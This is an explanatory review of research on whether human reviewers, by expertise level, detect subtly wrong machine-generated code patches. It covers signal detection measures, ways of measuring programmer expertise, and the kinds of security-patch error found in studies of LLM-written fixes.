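# Reviewer Expertise and the Detection of Subtly Wrong Machine-Generated Fixes

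## Plausible patches, correct patches and how detection is measured

A patch, or fix, is a proposed change to a program's code, meant to remove a bug or a security vulnerability. Programmers usually read it as a diff, which lists the lines the patch deletes and adds, with a little of the surrounding code for context. Most projects also keep a test suite, a set of short programs that each run some part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the one the developers expect. Before a patch is merged, or added to the main copy of the code, it commonly goes through code review, in which someone other than its author reads it and accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. On sites such as GitHub, reviewers read a pull request, which is a change submitted for merging.

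Many patches are now generated by software, an approach called automated program repair (APR). Early tools such as GenProg made many small variants of a faulty program, ran the test suite on each, and kept a variant that passed. Other tools fill in templates of common repairs. Language-model agents such as SWE-agent work more like a programmer at a terminal. They start from a bug report, open and edit files, run tests, and revise their edits based on the results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem common to both generations of tools. Because the tests guide the search, the resulting patch passes them but may work only for the cases they cover. A human reviewer often decides what happens to the patch next. Checking the natural assumption that a senior engineer decides better than a student requires a clear definition of a wrong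 patch and a way to score reviewers' judgements.

### What a passing test suite shows

A patch is plausible if it compiles and passes the available tests. It is correct if it removes the fault and otherwise preserves the program's intended behaviour. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a small function that copies *n* characters from one array (a row of characters in memory) to another and returns the number copied. If either array holds fewer than *n* characters, the function runs past the end, a fault called a buffer overflow. Of the function's three tests, two copy three characters and already pass. The third tries to copy four characters into an array with room for only three, and the program crashes.

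A repair tool can make all three tests pass by adding the condition `index < 3` to the loop, so that copying stops after three characters however many the caller requested. A call that requests ten characters now copies only three, which is a new bug. The original overrun also remains when the function copies three characters into a space of two.

Few reviewers would overlook that bare 3. A subtly wrong fix is harder to catch because it is a plausible but incorrect patch whose error is not obvious from reading the diff. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Django, a web framework written in Python. The task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but the project's test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches from coding agents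 passed without the conversion. The changed line looks normal, and to see the problem a reviewer must know or find out that the password might be a number.

How common this is depends on the quality of the tests, which can be poor. In Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs, *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) found 59 defects, 9.0% of those its experiments could use, for which deleting a single statement makes the whole suite pass. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real tasks from Python projects, and ran them on 11,041 agent patches that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. Letting the agent write extra tests has limited benefit, because a model that has misread the bug report can repeat the mistake in its test. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on two models' patches,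 all of which had passed such tests. Of these, 50 of 229 from one model and 58 of 176 from the other failed tests the experimenters had held back.

A failed test is good evidence against a patch, but a pass is weak evidence for it (*Decided or Open?*, 2026). Even a failure needs some care to interpret, because a broken build or an unreliable test can make a correct patch fail.

Judging whether a patch is correct also requires someone to decide what the program was supposed to do. *ComPass* (2026) defines a correct patch as one equivalent in behaviour to the developer's intended fix. This definition is workable, but developers seldom write down their intention in full, and their code is only one way of meeting it. In the Django password case, the request was to reorganise the code around a different function call, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it covered passwords that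 are numbers.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) encountered this problem in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested AI reviewers on 90 Django patches, 60 of which the stronger tests had marked as wrong. On rechecking, they moved eight of the 60 to correct, mostly because the failing test demanded a detail the bug report never mentioned, and moved three patches from correct to wrong. For 32 of the 55 patches that then counted as wrong, they still thought the report might not require what the test checks. Wu and colleagues also describe a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, five developers to a patch, and all five agreed on only 118. These doubts apply to any reviewer's score, because someone who "misses" a wrong patch may have read the bug report differently from whoever wrote the label.

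### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the tool did not flag (reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A reviewer makes the first kind of error by merging a bad patch because a respected tool produced it, and the second by looking only where the tool has placed a warning and missing a fault ten lines further down.

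The bias can also affect how people judge a change's description and links. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an agent writes a polished description of a small interface change and links the change to an unrelated bug report. The change's author approves both without checking, and every later step, including the choice of reviewer, builds on the wrong link. Nobody has yet counted how often this happens, but it is easy to believe.

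Automation bias, or over-trust, means accepting machine output more readily than its correctness warrants. A high acceptance rate alone does not establish it, because the patches may deserve acceptance or the reviewer may be just as lenient with colleagues. To isolate the bias, a study can show people the same patch under different provenance (who or what wrote it, or is said to have written it), or compare their decisions alone with their decisions after seeing the machine's answer. Comparisons of the second kind do not always find over-trust. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets from fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation, none of them about code, and found that when the AI was right and a person's first judgement was wrong, the person switched in only 34% of cases.

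### Accepting more and detecting less

If a study finds that novices accept more machine-written patches than experienced engineers do, that does not show that novices are worse at spotting errors. They may accept more patches of every kind, including correct ones.

Detection can be measured with two rates. Let H be the share of correct patches that a reviewer accepts, and F the share of wrong patches that the same reviewer accepts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers who use AI, measures appropriate reliance in an equivalent way, by how often people accept correct output (H) and how often they catch incorrect output (1 − F). The term "false alarm" varies between studies. Berger and colleagues use it when a person takes bad advice, while Shen and colleagues use it when a reviewer rejects a correct patch.

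Psychologists' standard method for combining the two rates is signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone against noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who oversee AI output. It also applies to patches. Each patch gives the reviewer some impression of how sound it is. Correct patches make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so those of correct and incorrect patches overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and accepts the patches above it.

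Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression that correct patches make and the average impression that wrong ones make. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold, measured from the point halfway between those averages:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who accepts correct and wrong patches at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards accepting patches, and a positive c towards rejecting them.

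Suppose two hypothetical reviewers, A and B, each receive 100 patches, of which 20 are wrong. A accepts 90% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, while B accepts 70% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. Sensitivity is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.03, for A and 0.524 + 0.524, or about 1.05, for B.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted (H) | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong patches accepted (F) | 60% | 30% |
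| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.77 | 0 |
| Accepted, out of 80 correct patches | 72 | 56 |
| Accepted, out of 20 wrong patches | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong patches as a share of all accepted | 14% | 10% |

A accepts twice as many wrong patches as B but is practically as good at telling them from correct ones. The two reviewers differ in their threshold for accepting a patch. If A became stricter and moved the threshold to the midpoint, A would accept about 70% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones, as B does, without learning anything new about code. A team of reviewers like A therefore needs a stricter standard or a stronger reason to reject patches. A team with a low d′ needs training, better tools or more time with the code, because telling it to be stricter would only make it reject more correct patches along with the wrong ones.

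Cruder scores can misleadingly favor either A or B. A makes the right decision on 80 of the 100 patches above and B on 70, so A looks better. If half the patches were wrong, A would be right 65% of the time and B still 70%, so B would look better even though neither reviewer had changed. In a study that showed only wrong patches, B would score 70% and A 40%, but someone who rejected every patch without reading it would score 100%.

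The threshold still matters, because the project has to live with what it merges. The bottom row of the table depends on both rates and on how many of the incoming patches are wrong. The 20% here is invented, though it is close to Yu and colleagues' one in five, and Shen and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for AI reviewers starting from 16.7%. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly treats over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. In the example, B keeps out six more wrong patches than A but also turns away 16 more correct ones, so B is the better reviewer only if merging a wrong patch does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That is surely true of a hole in a login system, but probably not of a typing error on a help page.

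These formulas assume that the impressions from correct and wrong patches follow bell curves of equal width, which nobody can check from a single pair of rates. They can also give infinite values on small samples. A reviewer who accepts none of four wrong patches has an F of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds a half to the count and one to the total, which turns 0 out of 4 into 0.5 out of 5, or 0.1. The result is then finite but depends partly on the correction, and an experiment with four wrong patches per person gives little information about any one person.

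### What studies measure in place of detection

Computing H and F requires a set of patches known to be correct or incorrect, with some of each, and a decision from each reviewer on each patch. Collecting this data takes a lot of work, and many studies of people and machine-written patches collect data that is easier to get.

Trust ratings are the most common substitute for measuring detection. Noller and colleagues surveyed 103 software practitioners and found that 72% were willing to review machine-generated patches and 80% agreed that extra material, such as test cases, would raise their trust. The survey is useful evidence about willingness, but it gave participants no patches to judge. A trust score is evidence about detection only when it can be compared with the correctness of the patch, because someone who trusts a wrong patch can give the same rating as someone who trusts a correct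 one.

Asking developers which of two patches they prefer comes closer to measuring detection. If exactly one patch is correct and developers must identify it, the share of right answers reflects sensitivity and is hardly affected by a general tendency to accept patches. Otherwise, both patches may be right, or both wrong, and developers may choose the tidier one or the one that looks more like their own code.

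Review time doesn't reliably show whether a reviewer found the fault. An expert may spot it and reject the patch in seconds, while a beginner may spend an hour on the patch and see nothing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) analysed online comments in which practitioners describe polished AI code getting quick approval because it looks professional and reviewers scrutinise it less. These are opinions, but if they are even partly right, a faster review may be a sign of more missed errors.

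People who say they intend to reuse a patch or rely on a tool are predicting their own behavior. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, distinguishes such stated willingness from what people do when given a particular recommendation. Like trust, the intention may also be sound or mistaken depending on whether the patch is correct, which the question does not cover.

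Real merge decisions have consequences, but they are an imperfect measure of error detection because reviewers reject patches for many reasons. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, to review pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of a set of human-written patches that the same projects had already merged. They could reject a patch for poor code quality, among other reasons, so a maintainer could reject a wrong patch without noticing the error.

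## How studies define and measure expertise

To test whether experts catch more wrong patches, researchers must first decide which reviewers count as experts. They do this in very different ways and often do not report how. In *Measuring Programming Experience*, Feigenspan, Kästner and colleagues reviewed 161 papers from 2001 to 2010 with experiments on how people understand programs. Years of programming was the most common measure (47 papers), followed by education (19) and participants' own estimates (12). Another 39 papers mentioned measuring experience without explaining how, and 45 did not mention it at all. A later review, *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), found 63 studies that took experience into account, only ten of which considered experience with the particular task.

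| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Student or professional status | Main occupation | Ability varies widely within both groups, and some students have jobs |
| Years of experience | Time in which to learn | Routine work can add years without adding skill |
| Job title | An employer's view of seniority | Standards differ between companies |
| Self-rating | A person's own view of their ability | Answers depend on the wording and on whom people compare themselves with |
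| Screening quiz | Basic programming knowledge | It cannot separate good programmers from average ones |
| Skill test | Performance on sample tasks | It takes hours and usually involves writing code, not reviewing it |
| Security training | Exposure to common vulnerabilities | People can pass a course and still overlook a flaw in unfamiliar code |
| Prior commits (recorded changes) to the project | Past contact with this codebase | A simple count gives a spelling correction the same weight as a redesign |

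### Tested skill, years and job titles

A skill test is the obvious standard for checking simpler measures of expertise, such as years of experience. Bergersen and colleagues developed one by having 65 professional developers solve 19 Java tasks over two days. *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021) reports that experience and tested skill were correlated in that study, but that the correlation was strongest in the first year of experience and disappeared after about four years.

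Tests of this kind use the Rasch model, which places people's skill and the difficulty of tasks on one scale. For a task that is simply right or wrong, the model is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019), in *Relations between effort estimates, skill indicators, and measured programming skill*, gave a five-task test to 104 professional Java developers at two companies, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. The test measures skill and task difficulty on the same scale, and a developer whose skill equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Skill varied considerably. The middle half of the developers covered 1.5 units of the scale, which means that a developer at the top of that range would have about an 82% chance of solving a task that one at the bottom had a 50% chance of solving.

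The usual indicators were poor measures of developers' skill. In the table below, a correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The last column shows how often each indicator correctly identified the more skilled of two developers, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Indicator | Correlation with tested skill | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|
| Job category (junior, intermediate, senior) | 0.14 | 57% |
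| Years as a developer | 0.28 | 60% |
| Years of Java | 0.31 | 62% |
| Self-rated programming skill | 0.29 | 65% |
| Confidence in knowing how to solve the tasks | 0.37 | 64% |

Of the developers the companies called senior, 26% scored in the lowest quarter, about as many as if the title had been assigned at random. This is partly because the two companies had different standards. The median junior developer at one scored higher than the median intermediate developer at the other.

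Experience did seem to matter on the hardest task, fixing a bug in a healthcare program and extending it. Only 4% of juniors solved it, compared with 19% of intermediates and 20% of seniors. Median experience was 2.4 years for juniors, six for intermediates and about eleven for seniors, so the pattern fits Bergersen's finding that the benefit of experience comes early. A study may therefore find a difference between beginners and developers with five years' experience, but none between developers with five years and those with fifteen.

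In *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, Dieste, Aranda and colleagues found that years of programming in industry had no visible effect on the quality or amount of working code. Years of programming in academia tended to help, as did familiarity with the editor and testing tools. The researchers combined ten quasi-experiments (studies that cannot assign people to groups at random), which involved 126 programmers from four companies and three universities. Each participant had two hours for a small programming exercise, and the researchers scored the code with prepared tests. They suggest that routine work doesn't improve performance the way deliberate practice does. However, they chose exercises outside every participant's field, so long-serving developers couldn't use much of what they knew. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020)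 also reports that years of experience were a weaker indicator of software quality than the programming language.

The studies above concern writing code. Software inspection, in which people read documents or code to find faults, is closer to patch review. In a set of commentaries that Feldt, Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2018, Per Runeson recalls a quasi-experiment on inspection from the 1990s in which the more experienced reviewers found fewer faults. Runeson had expected the opposite and rechecked the calculations several times.

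Studies that measure expertise in years may set different thresholds for it. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) split the 35 professionals mentioned in the previous section, who judged 189 patches, into 20 juniors and 15 seniors. The 35 had worked for 3.5 years on average, and the longest-serving had worked for ten. Dieste and colleagues label two to five years of experience "novice" and reserve "expert" for more than ten, so none of the 15 seniors would have been an expert on their scale.

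A finding that seniors catch no more wrong patches than juniors is weak evidence that skill makes no difference, because job title may reflect skill only loosely. If titles elsewhere correlate with skill as weakly as they did at Jørgensen's two companies, title would correlate with detection at only about 0.14 even if tested skill completely determined who catches wrong patches.

### Self-ratings and screening questions

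Self-ratings measure expertise fairly well among students. Feigenspan and colleagues gave 128 students at three German universities 40 minutes for ten tasks, most of which asked what a piece of code would print. Students' ratings of their own experience on a ten-point scale correlated with the number of correct answers at 0.54, although a technical fault meant that only 70 students gave this rating. The correlation was 0.40 for students' comparisons of themselves with classmates, 0.36 for years of programming, and 0.004 for years on larger projects, such as those in a company, perhaps because few second-year students had worked on any.

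The researchers limited their advice to undergraduates and guessed that years of experience would predict better among professionals. In Jørgensen's data, years and self-ratings predicted about equally badly, which doesn't support that guess. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023) recorded eye movements and brain activity while people read short Java programs, and again found self-estimates more accurate than the usual experience measures. It left open whether self-estimates would stay reliable when a job or promotion depended on them.

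Self-ratings also depend on how the question is asked. In *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018), developers rated their Java expertise twice, the second time with a description of five stages of expertise, and the description influenced their answers. Without a skill test, the researchers could not tell which rating was more accurate. A more elaborate questionnaire doesn't solve this problem. *Design, development, and preliminary validity and reliability evidence* (2026) presents a new scale of software-engineering self-efficacy for students, but self-efficacy is a person's belief in their own ability, and that belief can be wrong.

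Online recruitment adds the risk that participants cannot program at all. In one survey that Danilova and colleagues describe, 129 people recruited through a commercial panel said they had programming skill, but only 33 could work out what a few lines of simplified code would print. Danilova and colleagues therefore wrote 16 short multiple-choice questions and tested them on 50 known programmers and 100 people from groups unlikely to program. They then gave the questions to 52 workers on the platform Clickworker who had listed programming as a skill, and 42% did not meet the researchers' criteria. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) cites a similar problem on another platform, where participants gave misleading answers to qualify for studies. It also cites a recommendation to check participants more than once.

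A quiz like this tests only for a minimum level of skill, and even that takes care to measure. One question showed an "array index out of range" error and asked for the change that would fix it, a small task related to patch review. Twelve of the 50 known programmers got it wrong. In 2021, Danilova and colleagues also paid non-programmers to cheat using the internet, to see which questions they still couldn't answer. Anyone can now paste such a question into a chatbot, so a correct answer in an unsupervised survey is much weaker evidence of programming skill than it was then.

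### Security training and experience with AI tools

Studies often measure security knowledge by exposure. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked participants separately about their experience with Java and with security vulnerabilities. The possible answers ranged from no experience, through a tutorial, a course and a company internship, to professional practice. Separate questions are sensible because a good Java programmer may never have studied how attackers exploit software. However, the answers still describe where participants encountered security, and "professional practice" could mean a month of updating libraries or ten years of penetration testing. The skill tests described above do not provide a better measure of security knowledge, because they tested general programming.

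Experience with AI tools is arguably a separate kind of expertise, since a senior engineer may rarely use a coding assistant while a first-year student uses one every day. *Assessing novice programmers' perception of ChatGPT* (2026), a survey of 413 novices, recorded how often they used ChatGPT for programming, how familiar they were with its capabilities and whether they had used other AI tools. A separate question covered weekly programming time. All these answers are self-reported. Frequent users may learn to spot bad suggestions, or they may get used to accepting any code that runs. Until researchers compare these answers with performance on patches known to be correct or incorrect, AI-tool experience is worth recording but shouldn't count as skill in judging AI output.

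### The dispute over students as stand-ins

Most software-engineering experiments use students because they are nearby and inexpensive to recruit. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the results apply to professionals. In *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, Feitelson (2015) reviewed comparisons of the two groups and defended using students in many cases. Feitelson argued that graduation does not suddenly change a person's ability, and that the groups overlap so much that researchers should classify participants by ability instead. Many experiments also only test whether one tool is better than another, so their findings apply to professionals as long as the tools rank in the same order for both groups.

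Falessi, Juristo and colleagues took a similar position in *Empirical Software Engineering Experts on the Use of Students and Professionals*, after a discussion among 65 researchers. They cite a pair of experiments on finding faults in software requirements, in which a new reading method raised the detection rate from 21% to 38% among professionals and from 35% to 51% among students. Both groups improved by almost the same amount, so an experiment with students alone would have led to the right recommendation about the method. Falessi and colleagues hold that neither population is better in absolute terms, and would describe participants by how real, relevant and recent their experience is. When they surveyed the other researchers from the discussion, most disagreed with them about the drawbacks of using professionals.

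Dag Sjøberg and Gunnar Bergersen argue for studying professionals rather than students in the commentaries that Feldt and colleagues collected. They accept that the groups overlap but expect students to be less skilled on average. Small convenience samples will sometimes include strong students and weak professionals, they point out, so a study that finds no difference may have done so by chance. They also argue that a method can help one group and harm the other. In one of their experiments, pair programming helped juniors and hindered seniors, so even the ranking of methods may not carry over from students to professionals. Their argument is weaker on students, because they drew the skill curves for professionals from data on 262 developers but those for students from the general theory that practice improves skill.

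Feitelson defends using students in some studies, but he recommends those in their third year or later, with training where the task needs it. In one study he reviews, only 17% of students finishing their first year had a consistently workable idea of what happens when a Java program assigns one object variable to another. A reviewer without that idea could easily approve a patch that changes shared data by accident.

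A recent comparison of students and professionals shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of professional experience. In *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025) had 62 undergraduates and 42 professionals fix bugs in the same Pac-Man program. The students fixed 55% of their bugs and the professionals 28%. But the students had four bugs to fix in 40 minutes without interruptions, while the professionals had six bugs, 45 minutes and three interruptions. The students fixed about 2.2 bugs each and the professionals about 1.7, a much smaller gap. The students had also been trained in bug fixing and were in their fifth test session. The professionals at one office, who were the most junior and most often had master's degrees, did not perform significantly differently from the students.

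The argument that students can stand in for professionals in studies that rank tools has limited force for research on reviewing machine-written patches, because the difference between the two groups is what is being studied. An experiment with students can show that a warning label improves detection, but not how many wrong patches a team of senior engineers would let through. Feitelson's other point, that researchers should measure ability directly, applies fully.

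### How the choice of label can reverse a result

Studies can classify the same person differently. A master's student who has programmed for four years, the last two partly in a paid job, would count as a student in a study that sorts people by occupation and as a novice on Dieste's scale. Feigenspan and colleagues mention an experiment that recruited undergraduates as the low-experience group and graduate students as the high-experience group, which would make this student experienced. In Iannone's questionnaire, the student could truthfully tick "professional practice", the highest level, and still belong to the student group.

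Students who also have programming jobs can change a study's conclusion. A hypothetical experiment has 20 students, eight of whom have programming jobs, and ten full-time professionals. The invented figures below show the share of wrong patches each group rejects.

| Group | People | Wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Students without a job | 12 | 45% |
| Students with a job | 8 | 70% |
| Full-time professionals | 10 | 50% |

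When the reviewers are grouped by status, the students reject 55% of the wrong fixes on average and the professionals 50%, so experience doesn't appear to help. When the same reviewers are grouped by whether they have paid practice, the 18 who have it reject about 59% and the other 12 reject 45%, so experience appears to help a good deal. Both comparisons use the same decisions, but a study that reports only one gives its readers no way to discover the other.

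### Why 14 professionals are too few

Professionals are expensive to recruit, so their groups tend to be small. Iannone and colleagues had 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Suppose an experiment of the same size showed everyone one wrong patch, and 10 of the 14 professionals rejected it. Their rejection rate would be 71%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) of about 45% to 88%. The professionals could therefore be slightly worse than a coin toss or very good at rejecting the patch.

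Suppose that professionals in general reject 75% of such patches and students reject 50%, a difference large enough to matter to a company. With 14 professionals and 111 students, a standard significance test would detect this 25-point difference only a little over 40% of the time. Most experiments of this size would therefore find "no significant difference" between the groups.

Adding students barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the smaller group, the professionals. Showing each professional several patches helps somewhat by giving a steadier score for each person. But four decisions from each of 14 people are not the same as decisions from 56 people, because if the 14 happen to include three unusually careful reviewers, those three will be careful on every patch.

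Studies that measure expertise by years of experience or job title need even larger samples. In Jørgensen's data, years of experience have a correlation of 0.28 with tested skill, and a study needs about 100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. Dieste and colleagues also say that a study needs more than 100 participants, which is why they pooled ten experiments. Job titles have a correlation of 0.14, which requires about 400 people for the same chance of detection.

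## Patch analyses: which errors are hard to see

How well reviewers do, whether expert or beginner, depends on which wrong patches they receive. An engineer who notices every misused variable may still approve a fix that leaves attackers a second way in. Researchers have learned most about such errors by generating patches in bulk and examining them afterwards, usually without human reviewers. This work shows which errors reviewers face but reveals little about which ones they miss, since an error that turns up in half of all machine-written patches might still be one that any competent engineer spots at once.

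Many of the examples below come from FLAWED, a 2026 test of AI security patches by researchers at the password manager company 1Password. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two language models patch six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software thousands of times. Critics dispute the reported success rate, but 1Password published the patches, so anyone can check the errors in them.

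### Six kinds of error that survive testing

A patch can suppress the symptom and leave the cause. One of the six vulnerabilities in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) was in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding language models to Java programs. User text could reach an evaluator that runs expressions as code. A sound repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, but both models often escaped selected characters in the user's text instead, so that the evaluator would not treat them as commands. This stops the known attack, but an attacker who finds a character the patch doesn't escape could still exploit the evaluator. More than a third of the patches the study counted as closing the vulnerability were fragile in this way.

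An incomplete fix blocks the known attack but leaves another route to the same vulnerability. Davi Ottenheimer's hostile critique of FLAWED, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), accepts the study's finding that models repaired the route used in the proof of concept (a sample attack supplied with the bug report) but missed a parallel one. A human programmer can make the same mistake, because the report points to one place in the code and fixing that place stops the sample attack.

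Many security patches add a guard, a condition that rejects bad input. The guard can be too narrow and let some attacks through, or too broad and also reject legitimate input. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a PHP bug for which one patch throws an error whenever the inputs look unusual. The patch stops the crash but also blocks calls that PHP is supposed to handle, and PHP's existing tests still pass.

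Other patches close the vulnerability but also change unrelated behaviour. In FLAWED, some subtly altered how a program parses expressions. Others replaced an allowlist, which admits only listed items, with a denylist, which admits anything its author did not think to block.

A patch can also add a new flaw. "Copy Fail", another of the six vulnerabilities, let an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain higher privileges. The kernel maintainers, who know the code about as well as anyone, let through an off-by-one error (a limit that is wrong by one) in their first repair and corrected it in the next commit. Citing the paper's later pages, flyingpenguin reports that about a third of the models' patches contained the same error (129 of 400 from ChatGPT and 119 of 383 from Claude), although the models were not permitted to see that repair.

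The last kind is a missing change, like the text conversion left out of the Django password patches. The security consultancy Trail of Bits found a more dangerous case while auditing a cryptographic library in 2026. One division procedure took both the quotient and the remainder from an outside party who might be dishonest. The code checked that the quotient was a valid 64-bit number but never checked the remainder, so an attacker could have forged signatures and emptied accounts. This was original code, not a patch, but a security fix can just as easily check one of two related values and miss the other.

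The six kinds overlap. A denylist is usually both a narrow guard and a change in behaviour, and a missed route is also an omission.

### A path check that one character repairs

Suppose a program unpacks uploaded archives into the directory `/data/app`. Each file in an archive has a name, and the program joins that name to the directory to decide where to write the file. In a path, `..` means "go up one level", so an attacker can name a file `../../etc/passwd` and make the program overwrite a system file. This is called path traversal. A plausible patch in Python might be:

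```diff
 def target_path(name):
-    return os.path.join("/data/app", name)
+    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join("/data/app", name))
+    if not path.startswith("/data/app"):
+        raise ValueError("path outside target directory")
+    return path
```

The function `realpath` finds where a path leads after resolving every `..`. The next line rejects any path that doesn't start with the name of the target directory.

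| Name in the archive | Where it leads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `logo.png` | `/data/app/logo.png` | Accepted, correctly |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Refused, correctly |
| `../app-secret/keys.txt` | `/data/app-secret/keys.txt` | Accepted, wrongly |

The third path starts with the characters `/data/app`, so it passes, although `/data/app-secret` is a different directory. The check compares letters where it should compare whole directory names. Adding one character to the string in the condition repairs it:

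```diff
-    if not path.startswith("/data/app"):
+    if not path.startswith("/data/app/"):
```

With the final slash, `/data/app-secret/keys.txt` no longer matches.

This patch is easy to approve. It resolves the path before checking it, a step programmers often forget, and it passes a test using the reported attack. The mistake is visible in the code, but to notice it a reviewer has to think of the case in the third row of the table. The mistake can do harm only if the server has a neighbouring directory whose name begins with the same letters, which the code doesn't show.

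The repaired line rejects `/data/app` itself, which makes the guard slightly too strict for some archives, because they list their top directory as an entry. Python's `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths one directory at a time, can avoid both problems.

### Missing lines and distant code

A diff gives the reviewer something to look at for some errors and nothing at all for others.

| Error | What is in the diff | What would expose it |
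|---|---|---|
| Symptom suppressed | A sensible-looking check | The dangerous operation behind the check |
| Sibling path missed | A good repair in one place | A search for other code that does the same thing |
| Guard too narrow or too broad | A condition that stops the known attack | Inputs close to the boundary |
| Unrelated behaviour changed | An edit that looks like tidying | The code that relied on the old behaviour |
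| New flaw added | The faulty line | Close reading of limits, types and memory use |
| Needed change absent | Nothing | The requirement, or similar code that has the change |

Reviewers can see a wrong line and question it, but they notice a missing line only if they already expect it. That expectation has to come from the bug report, experience with similar bugs or knowledge of the project. Psychologists have found a similar asymmetry in learning experiments, where people pick up a rule more easily when it depends on a feature's presence than on its absence. This plausibly carries over to code, though the patch analyses don't test it.

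Errors that depend on code outside the diff take more steps to detect. The reviewer has to suspect that something elsewhere matters, find it, and work out what it assumes. Trail of Bits found an example in the same cryptographic library, in a procedure that multiplies 256-bit numbers. Before returning, the procedure discarded values belonging to the code that called it. The harm falls on the caller, so reading the multiplication alone may not reveal the error. The library's own tests didn't reveal it either. The auditors found it by having AI agents write machine-checked proofs of what each procedure does.

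Timing can hide an error in a similar way. One of the FLAWED vulnerabilities was a use-after-free in Chrome, in which the browser kept using memory it had already released. flyingpenguin reports that roughly 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved this error into a callback, a function that runs later, instead of removing it. To see the error, a reviewer would have to know what else can happen before the callback runs.

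Codebase familiarity should help most here, and general skill may help least. A security specialist new to a project can question the path check above, but will not know that a second upload routine exists in another folder. This argument is based on the nature of the errors and needs testing on people.

### What FLAWED measured

The six vulnerabilities were in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging system ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini command-line tool. Mierczuk and colleagues chose them because they were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, and because the maintainers' fixes were complex and touched several files, functions or code paths.

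ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote patches under three arrangements, ranging from a single attempt to free exploration of the code, and with nine versions of the instructions, some containing wrong information. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 540 patches per model for each vulnerability, or 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080 to score.

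| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, nothing else harmed | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fixed, a new one added, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. Actual rates ranged from 3% for the hardest vulnerability to 60% for the easiest.

The models succeeded less often when their instructions were wrong. 1Password gives a success rate of 31% when the models received only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the repair. flyingpenguin cites a much higher figure for correct guidance, 65.0%, from the original paper. Both accounts report a drop, but its size is unclear. Reviewers often read the same bug report as the model, so if the report identifies the wrong function, a patch to that function will look like exactly the fix requested.

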